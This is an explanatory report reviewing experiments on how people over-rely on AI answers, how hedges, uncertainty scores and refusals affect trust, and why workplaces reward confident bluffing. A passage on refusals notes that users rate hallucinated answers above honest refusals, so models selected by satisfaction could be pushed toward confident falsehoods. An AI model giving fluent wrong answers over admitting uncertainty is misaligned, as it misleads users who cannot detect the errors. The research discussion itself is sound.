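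In every comparison, people with access to AI almost stopped declining to answer. The result was much the same in Study 4, where people didn't have to ask for the AI's answer because it appeared automatically next to each question, as summaries now do in search engines.

Seeing the AI's answer led people to replace correct answers, as well as admissions of ignorance, with wrong answers. In Study 4, without AI or money, people answered 27 of every 100 questions correctly, got 38 wrong and declined to answer 35. With the AI's answer on the screen, they got 7 right and 92 wrong, and declined 1. Of the roughly 53 additional wrong answers, about 33 replaced an admission of ignorance and about 20 replaced a correct answer.

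Seven right answers per 100 is close to what someone would get by copying every stored answer. One of the 18 stored answers called a turtle green, which is correct under the researchers' marking scheme. Another described the football shirts as white with blue trim, which may also count because the scheme accepts "white". Copying everything would therefore have given between 6% and 11% right answers.

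After each question in Study 2, participants also rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. If these ratings are treated as probabilities, people without AI were overconfident by 2 points, since 27.6% of their answers were right, while people with AI were overconfident by 66 points.

This rise in confidence and the fall in declining to answer, from 44% to 3%, come from different experiments. Only Study 2 measured confidence, and there declining fell from 17% to 1%. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for a confidence rating encouraged people to guess. They write in their abstract that confidence "nearly doubled", which matches the group with money at stake, where it rose from 37.7 to 73.5. In the group without money at stake, it rose about two and a half times.

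### What ten cents changed

The payments were meant to give people a reason to admit ignorance. Since declining earned nothing, the confidence threshold was 50%.

The average result per question follows from the table:

result = 10 cents × (share right − share wrong)

This holds only if the share of right answers is out of all six questions, including those people declined. The paper doesn't state this outright, but its accuracy analyses cover nearly everyone. Analyses that counted only answered questions would have excluded anyone who declined all six.

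In Study 4, people with AI and money at stake got 14.3% of questions right, declined 7.1% and got 78.6% wrong. A right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong answer lost 10 cents and declining cost nothing, so they lost an average of 10 × (0.786 − 0.143) = 6.4 cents per question. People with AI also lost 6.4 cents per question in Study 2 and 6.0 cents in Study 3. Without AI, people lost between about half a cent and 1.2 cents per question. Over six questions, the loss with AI comes to between 36 and 39 cents, close to the £0.30 that participants earned for taking part.

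The money made people more careful. On average, they asked for the AI's advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. Among people with AI, the share of right answers rose by 5 to 8 percentage points across the three studies. But in Study 2, where the researchers explained the payments only once, the money had no clear effect on how often people declined to answer. With a reminder on every question, people with AI declined about 6 percentage points more often.

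Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the prediction that money would have less effect on how often people declined to answer when they had AI. That prediction failed in all three studies. In Study 3, for example, money raised the rate of declining by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The relative increase was larger with AI, where the rate rose from under 2% to almost 8%.

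The paper suggests that people with AI still declined so rarely because a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which they feel they know enough to reply. The confidence ratings suggest a simpler explanation: people trusted the AI too much. Those with AI and money at stake were 73.5% confident on average, well above the 50% needed to make answering worthwhile, so answering was the right decision given what they believed. A penalty for wrong answers can't correct that misplaced trust unless it makes people question the advice.

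It is also hard to blame participants for trusting the AI. They did not know that its advice was nearly always wrong, and they got no feedback that would have shown them. The researchers argue that relying on such poor advice can't have been sensible delegation, but most people are used to chatbots that are usually right about popular films. When the researchers put the same six questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on Monica's vehicle but often got the others right.

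The participants did miss one warning sign. Many would have had their own idea about a uniform or a hairstyle, and advice that contradicts one's own idea should usually lower confidence. People typically move only about a third of the way towards a human adviser's view, according to a review that Marcoccia and colleagues cite. The participants, by contrast, seem to have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

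### Wrong advice on puzzles people can solve

People can check their answer to an arithmetic puzzle by thinking it through, which is hard to do with a film detail. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat alone would cost $1.10.

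The three experiments involved 1,372 people. In the first, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

| First experiment | Puzzles answered correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| ChatGPT available and right | 71.0% |
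| ChatGPT available and wrong | 31.5% |

Access to ChatGPT raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong. These figures cover all the puzzles, but participants opened the chat on only about half of them, so the changes were presumably larger on the puzzles where they did consult it. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) mistakenly describes the figures as the changes when people consulted the AI.

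When participants consulted ChatGPT and it was wrong, they adopted its answer about 80% of the time. They consulted it on 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong, so they adopted its wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles (0.53 × 0.80). Accuracy fell by only 14 points, so roughly two thirds of the adopted errors probably replaced answers that would have been wrong anyway. This is plausible because ChatGPT's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give on their own.

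Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning the adoption of an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator, where a person hands over one task but stays in charge of the reasoning. The distinction is useful, but the experiments measured whether people gave the AI's answer, not how carefully they considered it. Someone who worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then found that ChatGPT agreed would count as having surrendered.

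Participants also varied widely around these averages. In the second experiment, 170 of 485 participants used ChatGPT at most once, and they were about as accurate as people working alone. Among those who used it more often and had no time limit, accuracy was 80% when ChatGPT was right and 20% when it was wrong. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. These are correlations, and participants chose how much to use ChatGPT.

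That experiment also gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit hardly changed how often they followed wrong advice (72% compared with 75%), but it lowered their accuracy when solving puzzles alone from 47% to 33%. A deadline may therefore make workers less able to do without the tool, even if it doesn't make them trust the tool more.

### Confidence rises whether or not accuracy does

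In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to ChatGPT raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its advice was wrong. Participants who happened to receive more wrong advice were not clearly less confident. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence on each puzzle separately, participants were about as confident when ChatGPT was wrong as when it was right.

This helps reconcile the experiments. The table compares confidence with accuracy in one study from each group of researchers. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, rounded after subtracting. In Shaw and Nave's row, accuracy with AI is calculated by assuming that exactly half of the advice was wrong.

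| | Accuracy without → with AI | Confidence without → with AI | Overconfidence without → with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fernandes and colleagues, second experiment | 49% → 67% | 68% → 86% | 20 → 19 points |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 46% → 51% | 65% → 77% | 20 → 26 points |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 2 without money | 28% → 10% | 30% → 76% | 2 → 66 points |

Confidence rose in all three, but accuracy rose a lot in one, rose slightly in another and fell sharply in the third. Having an AI answer makes people surer, and whether they become overconfident depends on how much the answer improves their work. Confidence and accuracy can rise together when the tool is right most of the time. But when a tool fails on a particular kind of question, people seem to have almost no sense that its answer is wrong.

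The rows are not exactly comparable, because the tasks differed and so did the measures of confidence. One group of researchers asked people how many questions they had got right, another asked for their overall confidence at the end, and the third asked after each question. The differences in overconfidence are probably too large for these details to explain fully, but the exact figures shouldn't be used to predict users' overconfidence from a tool's accuracy.

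People's confidence in these experiments gave some indication of whether they were right. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, a confidence rating 10 points higher was associated with 22% better odds of being right. If one answer had a 50% chance of being right, an answer rated 10 points higher would have about a 55% chance.

The rise in confidence may also not be specific to AI. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Fisher, Goddu and Keil, in which people who had searched the internet overrated how well they could explain things. Search results often include several sources that disagree, while a chatbot usually gives a single answer. Chatbot users might therefore lose a useful reason to hesitate, but none of these experiments compared the two.

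### Why agreement proves less than it seems to

People often feel most certain when the AI confirms what they already thought. Agreement is evidence that they are right, but it is weaker evidence if they and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose a lawyer gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right by herself, and a chatbot gets 80 right. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 56 questions (0.7 × 0.8 × 100) and both wrong on 6 (0.3 × 0.2 × 100). They therefore agree on 62 questions and are right on 56 of those, so she can be about 90% confident in an answer when the chatbot agrees with her.

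Now suppose that she also misses every question the chatbot misses. They are both right on 70 questions and both wrong on 20, so they agree on 90, and only 78% of the shared answers are right.

| | Both right | Both wrong | Shared answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors independent | 56 | 6 | 90% |
| All of the chatbot's errors overlap with hers | 70 | 20 | 78% |

The lawyer and the chatbot are as accurate as before, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. If she treats the chatbot as an independent second opinion, she will claim 90% confidence when only 78% is justified. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

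There are good reasons to expect some overlap between people's errors and a chatbot's. A misconception that is common among people is probably common in the text that models are trained on. A lawyer may also mention her own view in the question, which may bias the chatbot's answer towards it. Or she may read the chatbot's answer before she has formed a view, in which case her agreement is not a separate judgement. In Marcoccia and colleagues' Study 4, the advice appeared together with the question, so participants had no set time to think of their own answer first.

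Shaw and Nave designed their puzzles so that ChatGPT's wrong answers were the ones that come to mind first. Someone who thought "10 cents" and then read an explanation that reached the same answer would have felt confirmed. The researchers did not record what participants thought before opening the chat, so the experiment can't show how much of the extra confidence came from this agreement.

Disagreement with a chatbot can be more useful than agreement. If a lawyer and the chatbot give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so she has a clear reason to look it up. She gets that warning only if she commits to an answer before reading the chatbot's.

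### What brings belief closer to performance?

Paying people to judge themselves accurately did not seem to help. Fernandes and colleagues offered a bonus for accurate estimates in their second experiment, and ChatGPT users overestimated their scores by 3.8 points, compared with 3.5 in the experiment without it. The researchers did not assign the bonus at random, and it was only £0.50. Still, people who don't know which of their answers are wrong can't work out their score, even when paid to.

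People can learn from feedback whether they were right to follow an AI's advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer, and were told immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92% compared with 88%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong.

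That is an encouraging result, though incentives and feedback also made people better at the puzzles without AI:

| Puzzles answered correctly | Control group | Incentives and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 42% | 64% |
| ChatGPT available and right | 69% | 81% |
| ChatGPT available and wrong | 31% | 46% |

In the control group, people did about 12 points worse with wrong AI advice than with no AI. With incentives and feedback, the difference was about 19 points. Each person answered only one puzzle without AI, so the apparent increase could be chance, but there is no sign that incentives and feedback together made wrong advice less harmful. People given both did better with wrong advice than the control group did, mainly because they did better in general.

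The experiment also can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback, because participants got both or neither. Money alone had small effects on the film questions, which suggests that feedback may have caused much of the combined effect, but the tasks were so different that this is only a guess. Someone who learns that she got a puzzle wrong can look for the trap in the next one, but on the film questions, learning that a uniform was not yellow doesn't help her work out the colour of a turtle.

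Results achieved with AI can mislead learners about what they know. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, cited by Fernandes and colleagues, ChatGPT improved students' performance in mathematics by 48%, but those who had used it then did 17% worse in exams than a control group. A student who judged her progress by the assisted work would understandably have overestimated what she had learned. Trying some problems without the tool and marking them should give a more accurate picture.

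Fernandes and colleagues also recommend that designers ask users to reflect on their performance after a task, or make them stop and think before they accept an answer. These ideas are reasonable, but the paper did not test them. Asking people to reflect may achieve little by itself, since participants in both experiments looked back and estimated their scores, and were still wrong by almost four points out of 20.

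### How far do rigged questions and small stakes generalise?

Researchers deliberately give people wrong AI advice in experiments because, when the advice is right, following it after checking looks the same as following it blindly. Wrong advice lets researchers tell these apart. These experiments show what people do when the AI is wrong, but not how often it is wrong.

For that reason, the losses in these experiments are not an estimate of what AI does to work in general. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to ChatGPT added 25 points when it was right and took away 14 when it was wrong. If people went on using it in the same way, access would improve average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time:

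14.3 ÷ (25.2 + 14.3) = 0.36

Most tools that people use at work are probably well above that. The calculation counts every error equally, however.

People may well also decline to answer less often when they use better AI tools. The participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments never learned whether the AI was right, so they could not respond to its accuracy, except when it gave an occasional implausible answer. They would probably have declined just as rarely if the AI's answers had been good, and declining less would then have been an improvement. The researchers say that nobody has tested this, and they used only one kind of question.

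Film trivia also differs from professional work because participants had little reason to check the answers, whereas a lawyer can look up a case and her client pays her to do so. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere. But wrong advice also misled the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial, who had other references available, so its influence is not limited to people answering trivia for small sums.

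The effect of larger stakes is less clear. Even the risk of losing 10 cents made people consult the AI less, and the risk of losing a licence is a much stronger reason for care. Someone with more to lose might check every answer, or might consult the tool more often for the reassurance of a second opinion. But even a very careful person will only check an answer if she suspects it could be wrong, and in these experiments the AI's answers reduced that suspicion.

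Wharton Executive Education warns that workers who routinely defer to AI may gradually lose their capacity for independent reasoning. Shaw and Nave tested each participant in a single session, so their results can't show whether this happens or whether regular users instead learn where a tool is weak. Users can learn this only if they find out about the tool's mistakes. Participants who got feedback in the laboratory found out immediately, but workers may not find out for weeks.

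## Does it help when the model says how sure it is?

In the experiments on film questions and logic puzzles, people had almost no sense of when the AI was wrong. A model's internal probabilities are often a better guide, so a developer could try to help users by including this uncertainty in the model's answers. This works only if users notice the uncertainty and can act on it.

### How much of a model's doubt reaches its readers

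*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right 50% to 63% of the time.

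The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% |

The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people reading the models' explanations did little better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. Those who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly showed no sign of being better judges.

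In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in stated certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"). Their confidence rose with both. They trusted GPT-3.5's long explanations (a median of 115 words) more than its short ones (a median of 34), but were no better with the long ones at telling right answers from wrong. Asking a chatbot for a fuller explanation may therefore make someone more confident without good reason.

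Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence, using only the ratings where the two happened to match. In those ratings, readers' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with the ordinary explanations. But this was a simulation, and no participant used a system that hedged consistently. Real users might do better once they learned that hedges reflected the model's confidence, or they might stop noticing them.

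The matched wording did not help people answer more questions correctly. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so learning that an answer was doubtful did not help them find a better one.

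### "I'm not sure, but..."

A warning is more useful to people who can look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four.

For two of these groups, half the AI answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The group that saw AI answers without hedges got 64% of the questions right. First-person hedges raised this to 73% and impersonal ones to 68%, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People without AI got 74%.

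The next table separates the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong.

| Share of people's final answers that were right | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI that never hedged | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 95% | 33% |
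| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83% | 48% |

People who saw a hedge rejected more of the AI's wrong answers, but they also rejected some right ones. When the AI was wrong, about half of the people who saw a hedge still ended up with the wrong answer, compared with about a third of people who had no AI.

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better, but the evidence is thin because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. The table suggests that the two kinds of hedge may work differently. The impersonal hedge mainly affected the answer it was attached to, while the first-person hedge seems to have made people warier of the AI in general, including its unhedged wrong answers. This fits what participants wrote afterwards, when about 21% of the first-person group put the hedging down to limitations of the AI itself, compared with 7% of the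 impersonal group.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. They rated their willingness at 2.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 for the AI that never hedged and 3.4 for the one with impersonal hedges. A company that wants people to keep using its product therefore has some reason to choose the wording that seems to protect users less.

Readers also respond to the strength of a hedge, though not very consistently. In a trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those introduced with "I am certain it's". But they relied on 52% of answers introduced with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those introduced with "I'm pretty confident it's", even though the two phrases mean much the same. The published percentages are multiples of four, so each phrase probably got only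 about 25 responses, and part of that difference could be chance.

### Why a warning on every answer carries no information

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of which are wrong. If every answer comes with the same warning, the user can't use it to work out which 20 to check.

| The warning appears on | Answers with a warning that are right | Answers without a warning that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
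| All 100 answers | 80 of 100 (80%) | – |
| 30 answers chosen at random | 24 of 30 (80%) | 56 of 70 (80%) |
| 30 answers the model is least sure of | 15 of 30 (50%) | 65 of 70 (93%) |

If she has time to check 30 answers, she can expect to find six errors in the first two cases and 15 in the third.

A standing disclaimer, such as the notice under a chat window that AI can make mistakes, can do some good by lowering trust in general. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a study by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. But a user who becomes more suspicious of every answer will tend to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested a disclaimer, cautions that a disclaimer's effect may not last in long-term use.

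The hedges in the medical experiment were like the second case, because the researchers placed them at random. They told people nothing about which answers were wrong, and helped only by making people more careful. That was worthwhile because half the AI's answers were wrong. With a better AI, the same hedges could do harm. In the table of medical answers, a first-person hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same, adding such hedges at random would lower accuracy overall once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time:

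8.4 ÷ (8.4 + 3.0) = 0.74

For impersonal hedges, the figure is about 57%. Both figures are rough because each person saw only about two answers of each kind. But many tools used at work are right more often than that, so their hedges need to appear mostly on wrong answers to be useful.

### Numbers and highlighted words

A percentage is more exact than a phrase and can vary from one answer to the next. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which showing people an AI's numerical confidence improved their performance on tasks such as judging whether a text was positive or negative.

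The 2026 study by Villavicencio and colleagues was less encouraging. It followed the design of the "I'm not sure" experiment, with 192 people, eight medical questions and an AI that was right on half of them. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step in the argument, and a third saw the answer with doubtful words shaded red. A fourth group saw no scores.

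| | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No scores | 83% | 52% |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% |
| Doubtful words shaded | 89% | 57% |

None of the displays helped people reject wrong answers, and none significantly changed how many questions they got right. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often overall. People may have taken the unshaded words as confirmed, although the shading showed only how likely the model was to choose each word.

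People checked less when they saw the diagram. They clicked on a source link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% when they saw no scores, and they also searched the web less. Seeing the argument laid out with numbers may have made them feel they had already checked it. People who saw the single score directed their checking a little better. They reported searching the internet for 51% of the AI's wrong answers and 40% of its right ones. On questions this hard, however, searching often did not help. One participant described checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right.

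These results do not show that verbal hedges are useless. Villavicencio and colleagues designed their study to detect a doubling of the odds of a right answer, so it could easily have missed an effect like that of the first-person hedges in the 2024 study, which raised those odds by only about half. The scores also came from GPT-4o mini, and the researchers suspect that they were too high to be much help. Xu, Wen and colleagues report in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) that models asked directly for their confidence usually give figures between 80% and 100%, a range so narrow that it gives readers little help in deciding which answers to doubt.

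The trial that gave AI-trained physicians cues about how accurate the advice was likely to be had a more favourable result. Physicians can work out a diagnosis themselves when they see that the advice is doubtful, which most of the people answering medical questions online could not do.

Microsoft has turned some of this research into advice for designers. It recommends first-person hedges, citing the 2024 experiment, but its example, "I am 60% confident that…", uses a percentage, and the experiment tested only phrases. Microsoft also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and that designers should test them with their own users, which seems the sounder advice.

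### What people make of a refusal

A refusal protects people from a wrong answer without requiring them to notice a warning. It also withholds the answer when it would have been right. The medical experiment gives a rough idea of this trade-off, if we assume that someone who gets a refusal does as well as someone who has no AI. Compared with an unhedged answer, refusing would then raise users' accuracy by 31.7 points when the AI would have been wrong and lower it by 10.6 when it would have been right. Refusing is better on average if the answer has less than about a 75% chance of being right:

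31.7 ÷ (31.7 + 10.6) = 0.75

This threshold is based on only eight questions, and it applies to people who can search for themselves, as 93% of those without AI did. Someone with no other source would lose more from a refusal.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had 599 people rate an AI's replies to 18 questions. Participants were most satisfied with right answers, then with hallucinations, and least with refusals, although they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the right answers. They only had to rate the replies, so a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Still, a company that trains or selects its models by user satisfaction could favour false answers over honest refusals.

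Giving a reason for refusing to answer, such as conflicting information, made people more satisfied when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. Nahar and colleagues found that participants rated the answers of an AI that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of one that never refused.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied decisions instead of ratings in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. The advice was always sound and the researchers withheld it at random, so any difference in acceptance came from how people reacted to the system. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice they received when the AI sometimes withheld it, while the others tended to accept less.

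The researchers suggest that confident users find it tiring to keep comparing the AI's view with their own, and that an adviser that sometimes declines to answer reduces this work. If so, refusals may be more useful for a senior professional who ignores good advice than for a beginner who relies on it. But the study relied on people's own ratings of their expertise, and some may have misjudged it.

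### Making users think before they accept an answer

Designers can also change what users have to do. They can ask users for their own answer before showing the AI's, delay the AI's answer, or require a reason for accepting it. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing functions. They come from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

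*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people who had to consider why an AI's suggestions might be wrong relied less on the wrong ones than people who saw ordinary explanations. Users often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome.

Answering first shows the user where she and the AI disagree. Suppose again that the lawyer gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and her chatbot gets 80. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 38 questions, and she is right on 14 of those. If she looks up all 38 and finds the right answer each time, she finishes with 94 right answers. If she instead checks 38 of the chatbot's answers at random, she finishes with about 88.

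If she needs two minutes to form a view and five to look something up, she spends six and a half hours correcting 14 errors, or about 28 minutes on each. If she gets every question wrong that the chatbot gets wrong, the look-ups correct nothing, because the chatbot is right wherever they disagree.

A delay also takes time, but it doesn't force users to think, and they may spend it reading email. Requiring users to give a reason is easy to get around, since they can copy one from the AI's explanation.

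Professionals may also stop using a tool that creates too much work. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists in two of three departments ignored an AI's suggestions because dealing with them was too burdensome. It therefore seems wiser to require professionals to answer first only where errors would be serious or the model's confidence is low, not for every question.

### When a warning only shifts the blame

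Most participants who saw hedges in the medical experiment (102 of 186) thought the AI hedged because it could not answer the question properly. A few were more cynical, and one wrote that the AI hedged "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong".

That suspicion is reasonable when the same warning comes with every answer. A supplier can cite the warning after an error, as Meta's spokesperson did with the footer on the bot's advice, but users can't tell from it which answer to doubt. An organisation can test whether a tool's warnings are more useful than this by checking a sample of its answers for errors and comparing the error rates with and without a warning. If the two rates are about the same, the warnings don't help staff decide what to check.

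Even a well-placed warning leaves some users no better off. A junior employee may have no source to consult, nobody to ask and a report due in an hour. If she passes the answer on without the warning, her manager won't know there was any doubt, and she will probably get the blame if the answer is wrong.

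## Why do workplaces reward confident answers?

Managers often can't judge an answer on its merits, so they judge it partly by how sure the speaker sounds. A junior employee who deletes an AI's caveat before passing on its answer may therefore be making a sensible career choice.

Judging answers by confidence works as long as people who know the answer sound surer than people who don't. Suppose a manager puts a question to 100 employees, half of whom know the answer. Of the 50 who know it, 45 sound confident, and so do 15 of the 50 who don't. The manager hears 60 confident answers, 45 of them (75%) from people who know. Of the 40 employees who hesitate, only five know. Trusting confident answers is therefore a good rule for the manager, but it means that the 15 confident employees who didn't know get the same credit as those who did.

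### Confidence wins status and customers

In one study of whether overconfident people gain status in groups, Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012) asked MBA students to mark the names and terms they recognised on a list that included some invented ones. Those who claimed to recognise the most invented items later had the highest status in their project groups. According to a follow-up paper, *When overconfidence is revealed to others* (2013), highly confident people gained status whether or not their ability justified their confidence. It also cites as a limitation of the earlier work that other people were unlikely to discover the participants' true ability.

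Confidence also helps people sell advice. In the experiments in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011), advisers sold estimates to customers. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* describes a version in which the customers had to guess people's weights. They could see in advance how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser had chosen. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on.

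This escalation disappeared when each customer could only buy or refuse a single adviser's advice. The advisers were still overconfident, and their overconfidence still helped them sell, but competition increased it. A manager who asks three people the same question and goes with whoever sounds surest may create much the same competition inside a team.

### Does being found out cost them?

In later rounds of the weight-guessing game, customers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. In the follow-up on status, group members who learned that a colleague had been overconfident still viewed that colleague positively.

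Sarah O'Connor describes a harsher reaction in a Financial Times column that The Irish Times republished. A reader admires a pundit who writes on everything, until the pundit turns to the reader's own field and gets it wrong. After that, the reader doubts the pundit on every subject. This is an anecdote, but it suggests that an error damages credibility most when the reader knows the field well enough to spot it and takes it as a sign of how the pundit treats other subjects. But a manager who hears months later that a figure in a report was wrong may not remember who supplied it.

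### Doubt about oneself and doubt about the world

People dislike some expressions of doubt but not others. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast uncertain events, such as the outcomes of sports matches. Participants rated advisers who said they were "not sure" lower than confident ones, but they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range, stating a probability or saying one outcome was more likely than another.

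When participants chose directly between two advisers, most leaned towards the one whose advice included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. The one exception was that they disliked hearing "probably" from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident. In later studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) added confidence intervals to advisers' numerical estimates. Participants were more likely to prefer the adviser's forecast to their own when it included an interval in all but one study, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

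The wording of an answer can therefore matter more than the amount of doubt it expresses. A project manager who says "I'm not sure, but perhaps June" casts doubt on herself. If she says "between May and August, most likely June", she admits just as much uncertainty but shows that she understands the project. Users seem to treat chatbots similarly. In the medical experiment with the fictional search engine, "I'm not sure, but" made people less willing to use the system, while "It's not clear, but" did not.

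Differences in design may explain why people favoured confident advisers in one set of experiments but did not penalise uncertainty in the other. Customers in the weight-guessing game had to choose an adviser before seeing the advice, so they had little except confidence to judge by, whereas Gaertig and Simmons's participants could read the advice.

The kind of question probably matters too. In a talk on experts' forecasts, Rude (2023) asks whether the way people perceive the uncertainty could reconcile the two lines of research. People distinguish between things nobody can know yet, such as the result of Saturday's match, and things somebody could know now, such as a person's weight. A range seems realistic for the match, but for a fact an expert could look up, it may suggest the speaker hasn't done the work.

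Many of the questions employees ask AI are about such facts, like whether a court case exists or what a contract says. An adviser who gives a range also gives the listener something to use, while one who only says "I don't know" does not, so these studies are weak evidence that a manager would welcome that answer.

### When bluffing pays

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how these rewards affect an employee who doesn't know the answer to her manager's question.

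She can offer an answer that has probability *p* of being right. The manager accepts it, which earns her *A*. If the answer is wrong, somebody catches the error later with probability *d*, and she loses *L*. If she instead says that she doesn't know, she loses *c*, the cost of looking ignorant. On average, bluffing is worth *A* − (1 − *p*)*dL* to her and admitting ignorance is worth −*c*, so bluffing pays when

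(1 − *p*)*dL* < *A* + *c*

If *p* = 0.6, *d* = 0.5, *L* = 10, *A* = 1 and *c* = 2, her expected loss from being caught bluffing is 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2. Bluffing gains her 1 and spares her the penalty of 2 for admitting ignorance. This total benefit of 3 exceeds her expected loss, so she does better by bluffing. If admitting ignorance carried no penalty, the benefit of bluffing would be only 1, and honesty would be the better choice.

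The same formula gives her personal confidence threshold:

*p* = 1 − (*A* + *c*) ÷ (*dL*)

With the numbers above, she answers whenever she is more than 40% likely to be right. If she isn't penalised for admitting ignorance, her threshold rises to 80%. That may still be too low for her employer. If an error does the firm 24 times as much harm as a right answer does good, it wants her to answer only when she is more than 96% likely to be right.

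A firm could close that gap by punishing errors more severely, but this would also give people a reason to hide their errors. Errors would then be less likely to be caught, so the harsher punishment would lose some of its effect.

Admitting ignorance is also harder for some people than for others. O'Connor writes that saying "I don't know" has become harder for her over the years, because experts think they ought to know and fear for their credibility. If she is right, it is hardest for the people whose answers colleagues are least likely to question.

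### How AI changes the calculation

Before chatbots, a convincing bluff took some work. If that work counts as a loss of 1.5 for the employee in the first example, her total loss from bluffing is 3.5, more than the 3 she stands to gain, so she admits that she doesn't know. With a chatbot, the work takes seconds, as it did for the business-school student who read out ChatGPT's replies in lectures.

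AI can also change the other numbers. The table keeps *A* at 1 and *L* at 10 and leaves out the work of preparing an answer.

| Situation | *p* | *d* | *c* | Expected loss from being caught | *A* + *c* | Does bluffing pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admitting ignorance is costly | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
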